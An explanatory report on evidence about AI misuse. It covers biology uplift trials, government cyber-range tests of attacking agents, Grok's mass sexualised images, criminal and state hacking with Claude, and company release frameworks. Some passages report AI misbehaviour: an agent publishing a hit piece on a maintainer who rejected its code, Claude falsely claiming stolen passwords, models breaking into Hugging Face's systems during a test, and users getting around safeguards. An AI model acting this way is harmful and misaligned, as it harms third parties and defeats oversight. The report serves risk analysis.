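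Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high as without them. On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts who used the internet but no models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

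Unlike on the other tasks, models made no real difference on a long virology design task, where people scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model. If so, models helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right source, which a patient person can sometimes do with a search engine. However, the researchers also mistakenly left out part of the instructions for this task, so it is hard to conclude much from the result.

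The study was small, and participants knew whether they had a model, which can affect how hard people try. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered them. That conclusion seems a bit strong, because some questions may never have triggered a safeguard, and participants who ran into one may not have mentioned it.

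### Why better answers may not lead to better laboratory work

Both studies used models from the same few months, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models doesn't explain why the results differ so much. Differences in the tasks and users are more likely explanations.

Experts write most biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and include the relevant facts in the right technical terms, while a novice in the lab has to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also couldn't tell when an answer was wrong or incomplete. Some of the knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like, is hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the study, the people with models came to see them as less helpful, while the people without them increasingly believed that a model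 would have helped.

Laboratory work also requires many steps to succeed in a row. Someone with a 60% chance of getting through each of five independent steps will complete all five only about 8% of the time. Counting only full completions can therefore hide real progress, because someone who fails at the fourth step is scored the same as someone who never started. Small gains at each step can also compound. If a better model raised the chance at each step from 60% to 70%, the chance of completing all five would double to about 17%.

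Many participants also got less help from the models than they could have. In the Active Site trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work to one. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, with 49.2% against 25.3% on one molecular biology test. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with a model, and a trial with inexperienced users can understate what a practised user would achieve.

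Neither study measured how much models help trained biologists, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but they start with a better chance of success. If a model raises a novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.5%, it multiplies that chance by five but adds only 0.4 percentage points. If it raises an expert's chance from 20% to 30%, it multiplies that chance by only 1.5 but adds 10 percentage points, 25 times as much as for the novice.

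### How a trial with older models dates

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the Active Site trial to find out where the participants with models had gone wrong. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on how participants chose materials for one of the tasks, a step that people can do entirely on a computer.

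In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill. But many had also requested wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four others chose an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

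The models had often given wrong advice about which materials to choose. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written requests much better. This weakens the reassuring interpretation of the original trial, that no chatbot could help people overcome a lack of practical skill. However, nobody repeated the lab work with a newer model, and the people who chose the right materials may have been more able to begin with.

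An experiment in programming suggests how quickly results like these go out of date. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same piece of software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Laboratory work may improve more slowly than programming, because cells still take the same time to grow. Even so, a trial that takes half a year to publish will usually describe models that people have already stopped using.

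### What a simulated company network measures

Cybersecurity researchers can test an attack more directly, because an agent can carry out most of it without a person. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player finds a weakness in a system and retrieves hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used these at first but found them too simple. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that they lack realism and rarely include monitoring by defenders.

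AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks like a company's. An agent starts with some limited access and a goal, such as taking control of the most important machines. It has to explore the network, break into one computer after another, and recover from its mistakes over many hours. The score is the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the goal. Unlike a set of puzzles, a range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

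A range test usually has no comparison group of people working without a model, so it doesn't measure uplift the way the biology trials do. Instead, it compares models on the same network. The missing group matters less if the agent needs no help, because a person who could never break into a network alone then only has to state the goal.

### From three attempts in ten to every attempt

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize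 the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but did not know whether it could succeed against a well-defended one.

A month later, a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It was also the first model to complete the institute's other range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

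AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has many of the protections that security experts recommend. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers didn't plant a route for an attacker to find.

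AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models reached the goal each time a run finished, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI also considers that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber capability.

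| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small but hardened (set up to resist attack) |
| Planted route for an attacker | Yes | No |
| Automatic defences | No | Yes |
| People or AI systems responding to the attack | No | No |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same network make it unlikely that the result was due to an easy test.

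The models also did more than run known attacks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

### The distance between a range and a real network

Several conditions of the December test favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same results. Zorz lists further conditions from the technical report. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. The testers had turned off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.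 A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, which the institute had not intended.

Other differences make the test harder to interpret but don't clearly favour either side. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on, and no real users or old, forgotten systems. Real users click on things they shouldn't, and old systems often have known flaws, so some companies may well be easier to attack than Zero Energy. AISI points out that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

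The most important difference between a cyber range and a real network is probably that nobody responds to attacks on the range, so an attacker can keep trying after a failure. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did in April, has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a real network, the first failure may alert a security team, who can then shut the attacker out. Reliability therefore matters more against a defended target, which makes the rise from a 30% success rate to success on every run more worrying than the price.

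GPT-6 Astra seems worse at staying hidden than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model scored 100% on individual challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, yet GPT-6 Astra beat it every time, so the word evidently covers a wide range of defences.

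Scores on fixed benchmarks are even weaker evidence of how a model would perform against real targets. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built around software vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, points out that the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the older ones may have appeared in the model's training data. Either way, the perfect score didn't mean that the model could exploit any flaw. But a score of 39% is still worrying, because an attacker with many possible targets needs only one with a flaw the model can exploit.

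A rough calculation with invented figures shows how these conditions affect q. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the developer's safeguards, and then a 20% chance of finishing before anyone at the target notices. If the model always succeeds on an undefended network, q is 2%. If it succeeds 30% of the time, q is 0.6%. If the attacker had the model that always succeeds, but without safeguards, q would be 20%. The chances might not be independent, but once a model almost always succeeds on the range, q depends mostly on the safeguards and the defenders, which the range test didn't measure.

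The tests also go out of date quickly, as the biology trials do. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted.

### How many people would try, and what would stop them?

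Uplift trials and cyber ranges cannot measure p, the share of users who attempt serious harm. The participants in the biology trials were volunteers helping with research, and the agents on the ranges attacked because the testers told them to. Records of real attempts are better evidence, though they omit attempts that nobody detected.

The number of attempts may also depend on the chance of success. Some people who would like to break into a company don't try, because they know they would fail. If a model raised q tenfold and this encouraged twice as many people to try, there would be 20 times as many successful attacks on average. Someone who estimated the model's effect from q alone, assuming p stays the same, would underestimate the risk.

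In biology, it is also unclear how much success in the lab would add to the risk of an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* put this question to biology experts and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They had expected the Active Site trial to find a large benefit, with 27% of people succeeding with models and 12% without. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

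One way to get that answer is to suppose that people like the trial's novices account for a quarter of the present risk. If their part rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would double. The forecasters may have reasoned quite differently, and they had already overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but nobody has yet been able to check the estimates against an outbreak.

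## What has happened where access was lightly restricted?

Records of real use sometimes show how many people will attempt harm once they have access to a capable tool. In the best-documented case, ordinary users of a social network made millions of sexualised images in under two weeks. Other cases involve a few skilled criminals, or people who meant no harm.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

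Grok is a chatbot built into the social network X and developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Many people asked it to remove the clothes from pictures of women and, in some cases, children.

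Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Estimates of how many were sexual depend on the definition. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It counted sexualised images of men and children as well as women, and it treated swimwear as revealing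 clothing. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center found 12,995 such images, or 65% of the sample, which scales up to about three million.

The same sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which the Center estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the count is small, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000, and errors in judging age would widen that range. The lower figure works out at one image every 50 seconds on average.

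Neither estimate separates images of people who hadn't consented from the rest, which may include pictures of the users themselves or of invented people. Indicator reports that the detection company Copyleaks tried to count non-consensual images on 31 December and found roughly one a minute in the stream it observed. That figure was deliberately cautious and came from the start of the surge, so it doesn't contradict the larger ones. Nobody knows how many people were victims. The counts also cover only public posts. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

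This case looks quite different from that of the rare attacker with a small chance of success, because a request took one sentence and required no skill or special materials. The share of users involved could still have been small. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features by the end of March. Even if a different person had requested each of the three million images, those people would be less than 3% of that number.

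Other tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, so some of these users could have made similar images elsewhere. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Videos are harder to make than still images, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But people had to seek out that forum, while Grok posted the altered picture in the replies to the victim's own post, where friends and strangers could see it. Much of the added harm came from posting the pictures publicly, and a test of the image model alone would have missed that harm.

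### Limits on paper and limits in practice

X had a "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation, and xAI's terms also forbade it. Virginia and Oregon, which sued Musk's companies in November 2026, allege that Grok had few working safeguards. According to Virginia, xAI instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Oregon alleges that xAI failed to test Grok adequately before release or to filter requests and images properly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

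The company replied that people had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards. Some probably did, since users traded jailbreaks openly. But it is hard to believe that this explains the millions of images Grok posted in public, many in response to plain requests.

X changed access in steps. On 8 January it limited image creation through Grok's X account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. However, paying users could still create images that undressed people, and Virginia argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable." Futurism also noted that the web version remained free.

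On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block didn't apply to Grok's app or website. In June Wired journalists found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the limits were circulating publicly. By November the company said it was screening every request before generating an image, and every image afterwards.

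The drop after 8 January suggests that even a small obstacle deters many casual users, although the craze may have been fading anyway. The later findings show that a restriction does little to stop determined users when it covers only one of several routes to the same model.

### The regulators' response

Malaysia and Indonesia imposed temporary bans within weeks. Most other governments opened investigations, which have progressed far more slowly than the images spread.

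Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January. Three weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert, it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom can therefore examine how X handled the images but can't pursue xAI, which developed the tool that made them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by mid-October the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued even provisional findings. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

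The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The case was still unresolved in early December. Large platforms in the European Union must publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, but this duty does little if a company can choose which of its products to assess. Vergnolle points out that X produced three assessments without mentioning Grok.

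French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of an investigation that also covers its algorithms. In May the Paris prosecutor put investigating judges in charge, after Musk had failed to appear for questioning, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January to demand stronger measures, and Oregon and Virginia sued ten months later. In July xAI itself sued a 67-year-old man whom it accused of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026).

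A European ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December. Providers may no longer put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making such images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but it may prove harder to enforce against small websites than against a large company with offices in Europe.

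### Crimes by a few people using Claude

The Grok images probably came from a very large number of people. In 2025 Anthropic described two cases in which a handful of people used its model Claude to do serious damage. Claude was available to almost anyone, but Anthropic trained it to refuse harmful requests and monitored its use, so access to Claude was more restricted than access to Grok.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report Anthropic published in August 2025, describes how a criminal used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to spot similar activity and shared technical details with the authorities.

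Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the second case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Over about ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts and notified the affected organisations.

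Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. This estimate measures labour, not how much Claude raised the group's chance of success. A state's hackers could presumably have attacked some of the same targets without it. Saved labour still matters, because the same staff can attack more organisations. Claude also made mistakes that held the group back, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

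Reports from early 2026 describe more ordinary uses. In its February *AI Threat Tracker*, Google's Threat Intelligence Group said that hackers working for several governments were using Google's Gemini model to research targets and write deceptive messages. The group had not seen any of them gain a breakthrough capability. That is reassuring about the models of the time, but the report came months before models could reliably break into AISI's hardened test network.

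OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from the same month, reports that ChatGPT refused when a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI found signs that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on it.

### Mistaken bug reports and an agent's grudge

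Some of the harm came from people who probably thought they were helping, or who wanted a reward. A very large number of devices and programs depend on curl, a free program for transferring data. From 2019, its developers paid people who reported real security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the scheme had uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000. But people had begun sending long, plausible reports, apparently written by AI models, about flaws that didn't exist.

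More than 15% of reports had once turned out to be correct, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. The developers went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to more than twenty. Each false report could take several people hours to rule out, and the harm came from many such reports adding up. At the end of January 2026 the developers themselves stopped paying rewards, to remove the incentive for careless submissions.

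AI models also helped curl. In autumn 2025 a researcher used AI tools to compile a long list of possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes. How useful the reports were depended largely on whether the sender could tell a real problem from an invented one. A ban on AI-written reports would have stopped the useful ones too.

The other case involved a single AI agent, which submitted code to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, turned down the code because the project required a human to take responsibility for such changes. The agent then published a blog post that named Shambaugh, accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

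The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer with a model of their choice. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, denied asking for the attack, and described switching between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This account is hard to verify. If it is true, the main failure was that the agent could publish text about a real person without anyone's approval. The developer's monitors would have had trouble catching this, since a request to write a critical blog post is usually harmless.

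Shambaugh answered in public, and the damage seems to have been limited. Someone with less technical knowledge, or an employer who found the post in a search, might not have realised that an agent had written it.

### The limits of incident data

Companies can report only the misuse they detect. If a company catches half of 200 cases one year and 90% of 150 cases the next, its reports will rise from 100 to 135 although misuse has fallen by a quarter. In the Grok case, Oregon cites a rise in the reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the American clearing house for such reports, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The increase fits the other evidence of abuse, but better detection or more cautious reporting could also have contributed. Fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI had submitted since the start of 2025 initially gave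 investigators enough information to act on.

This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. A developer that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will seem to have a more dangerous product than one that doesn't look. Developers' reports also don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps if companies let them. Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X went well beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's attempt to study it.

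Seventeen organisations are very few compared with the millions of people who used Claude for ordinary work, which is good evidence that serious misuse is rare. But one criminal harmed all seventeen, so rare misuse can still do a lot of harm. Incident reports also leave out the attacks that defenders prevented with the same models, so we can't tell from them whether access did more harm than good.

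It is often unclear how much a model contributed. Nobody disputes which model made the Grok images, though some users might have used another tool instead. In a data theft, investigators have to establish that the thief used a model and then guess what the thief could have done without it. That guess usually can't be confirmed, because there is no way to repeat the theft without the model and compare the results.

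A few years without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If catastrophes happened at random at an average rate of one a year, there would still be a 5% chance of none in three years. By then, more capable models would also have replaced the original ones.

If figures on victims from police forces, hospitals, insurers and helplines stayed level after a capable model became widely available, both where many people used it and where few did, that would be good evidence that light restriction had not caused the kinds of harm those figures cover. Such figures would be more convincing than developers' reports because they don't depend on a developer noticing the misuse. Trials finding that current models don't increase people's ability to cause harm would support the same conclusion.

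Researchers could also study what happens when a company tightens access. If total harm stays the same because people move to other tools, the looser access added little to it. X's decision to charge for image editing was an accidental test of this kind. Images from Grok's account fell sharply, but nobody has published matching counts for Grok's own app and website or for rival nudification sites, so we don't know how many of those users stopped and how many went elsewhere.

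## How do companies decide how much access to give?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, narrower access or more time before release. The frameworks differ in detail but involve roughly the same steps. The companies carry out most of these steps themselves, for products they want to sell.

### From a test result to a release

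A company must first find out what the model could do for a determined attacker. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers examine three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). They use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, because an attacker might get around the refusals and build good tools too. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Automated tests come first, and if they leave doubts, OpenAI can bring in outside experts or run laboratory trials.

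The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of severe risk. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help making a known biological or chemical weapon. It is Critical if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

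The amount of help depends on what the company compares the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. The threshold for new weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline is important because a long series of small improvements might never cross a threshold if companies compared each model only with the one before it.

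In the third step, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen, both with a malicious user directing the model and without anyone asking it to cause harm. They consider only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The framework therefore wouldn't cover a flood of sexualised images like the one on X, or the thefts from 17 organisations. OpenAI has other policies for harms of that size, but they don't have thresholds like these.

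Next, the company tests whether its safeguards would block those routes. OpenAI can argue that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did too much damage, or that the people with access can be trusted. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as how often people hired to attack the safeguards get past them, how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, or how many new accounts a banned user can open. For its most dangerous models, Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

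The frameworks are vaguer about benefits. Anthropic commits to explaining in writing whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and Google DeepMind aims for safeguards that are proportionate to the risk and leave room for innovation. OpenAI's safety advisers assess the model's abilities, the possible harms, the safeguards and the risk from other companies' models. Benefits aren't on that list, though they can influence the executives who make the final decision.

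A company can set different limits for different users and model abilities. Google DeepMind sometimes gives a small group of trusted testers access without the full assessment, if its reviewers consider the risk acceptable.

Finally, the company is supposed to revisit the decision. OpenAI reassesses a model if its safeguards seem to be failing, or if it plans a significant change such as letting customers fine-tune the model. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, considers misuse a relatively low-stakes problem for models that stay on the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the developer could then withdraw the model. This seems right for fraud and many cyberattacks, but it is less reassuring for biology, where the first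 misuse anyone notices might be an outbreak.

### How the three frameworks differ

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Misuse the thresholds cover | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity | Known and new biological or chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation |
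| What triggers a limit | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Significant help with known weapons: monitors, with exemptions for trusted users. Help with new weapons: the same protections over more subjects | A "critical capability level": no outside release until reviewers accept the remaining risk |
| Who signs off | The chief executive or someone they name; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a separate trust | "The appropriate governance function" |
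| Can it relax if rivals do? | Yes, on three conditions | It will keep its basic protections, but doesn't promise to meet its stricter recommendations alone | Yes, as one factor in judging the risk |

All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Anthropic has no threshold for cybersecurity. It can still restrict hacking under its usage policy, but its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't set a level of cyber ability at which it must do so. Google DeepMind has a very general cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

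At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can decide without it. The board's safety committee oversees the process, and the board can overrule the executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind describes legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name the person or committee that can stop a release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the governance section "thin" and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

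The companies also respond differently when a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and believes the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind treats a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk.

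Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its commitments, separating what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

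Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its rivals, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the rivals with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It promises no delay if some rivals are careful and others aren't. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risk from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve.

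Comparing a release with what rivals offer is reasonable, because a safeguard achieves little if attackers can use another model. But two companies can each use this argument to justify their own release by pointing to the other's. If both offer equally capable models with weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, since attackers would switch, even though withdrawing both would remove most of the added risk. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival limits this problem but doesn't solve it, because OpenAI could meet the requirement by being only slightly stricter.

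### GPT-5.6 and the case for broad access

In July 2026 OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and released them to the public. OpenAI reported in its system card that the two more capable models could find flaws in software and write parts of an attack, but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a hardened target without help. This limit kept them below the Critical level.

OpenAI then argued that broad access would make people safer because the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders who had the models could repair their systems first. Restricting all security work would have shut out many of the people who do those repairs. OpenAI chose to let everyone use the models for everyday security work, to make large-scale malicious use harder, and to keep the most sensitive help for trusted defenders.

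One difficulty with this argument is that attackers also need to find flaws. A skilled criminal could use the model to find a flaw and write the rest of the attack by hand, so the model's weakness at complete attacks mainly holds back people who lack that skill. Defenders also have to install a repair before it protects anyone, which can take a large organisation weeks. The argument is therefore strongest for software whose makers can update it quickly, and weaker for old hospital equipment that people are afraid to change.

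Broad access had drawbacks for ordinary users too. OpenAI estimated that the safeguards on the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It expected them to interfere with some harmless work, and let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The company also warned that the defenders' advantage might shrink as models got better at attacking. Less than a month later, it announced that it might have a model that was better at attacking.

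### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI disclosed on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, a model still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

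OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It had already slowed down because other OpenAI models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

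OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). On the version of ExploitBench rebuilt with 20 recent flaws, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

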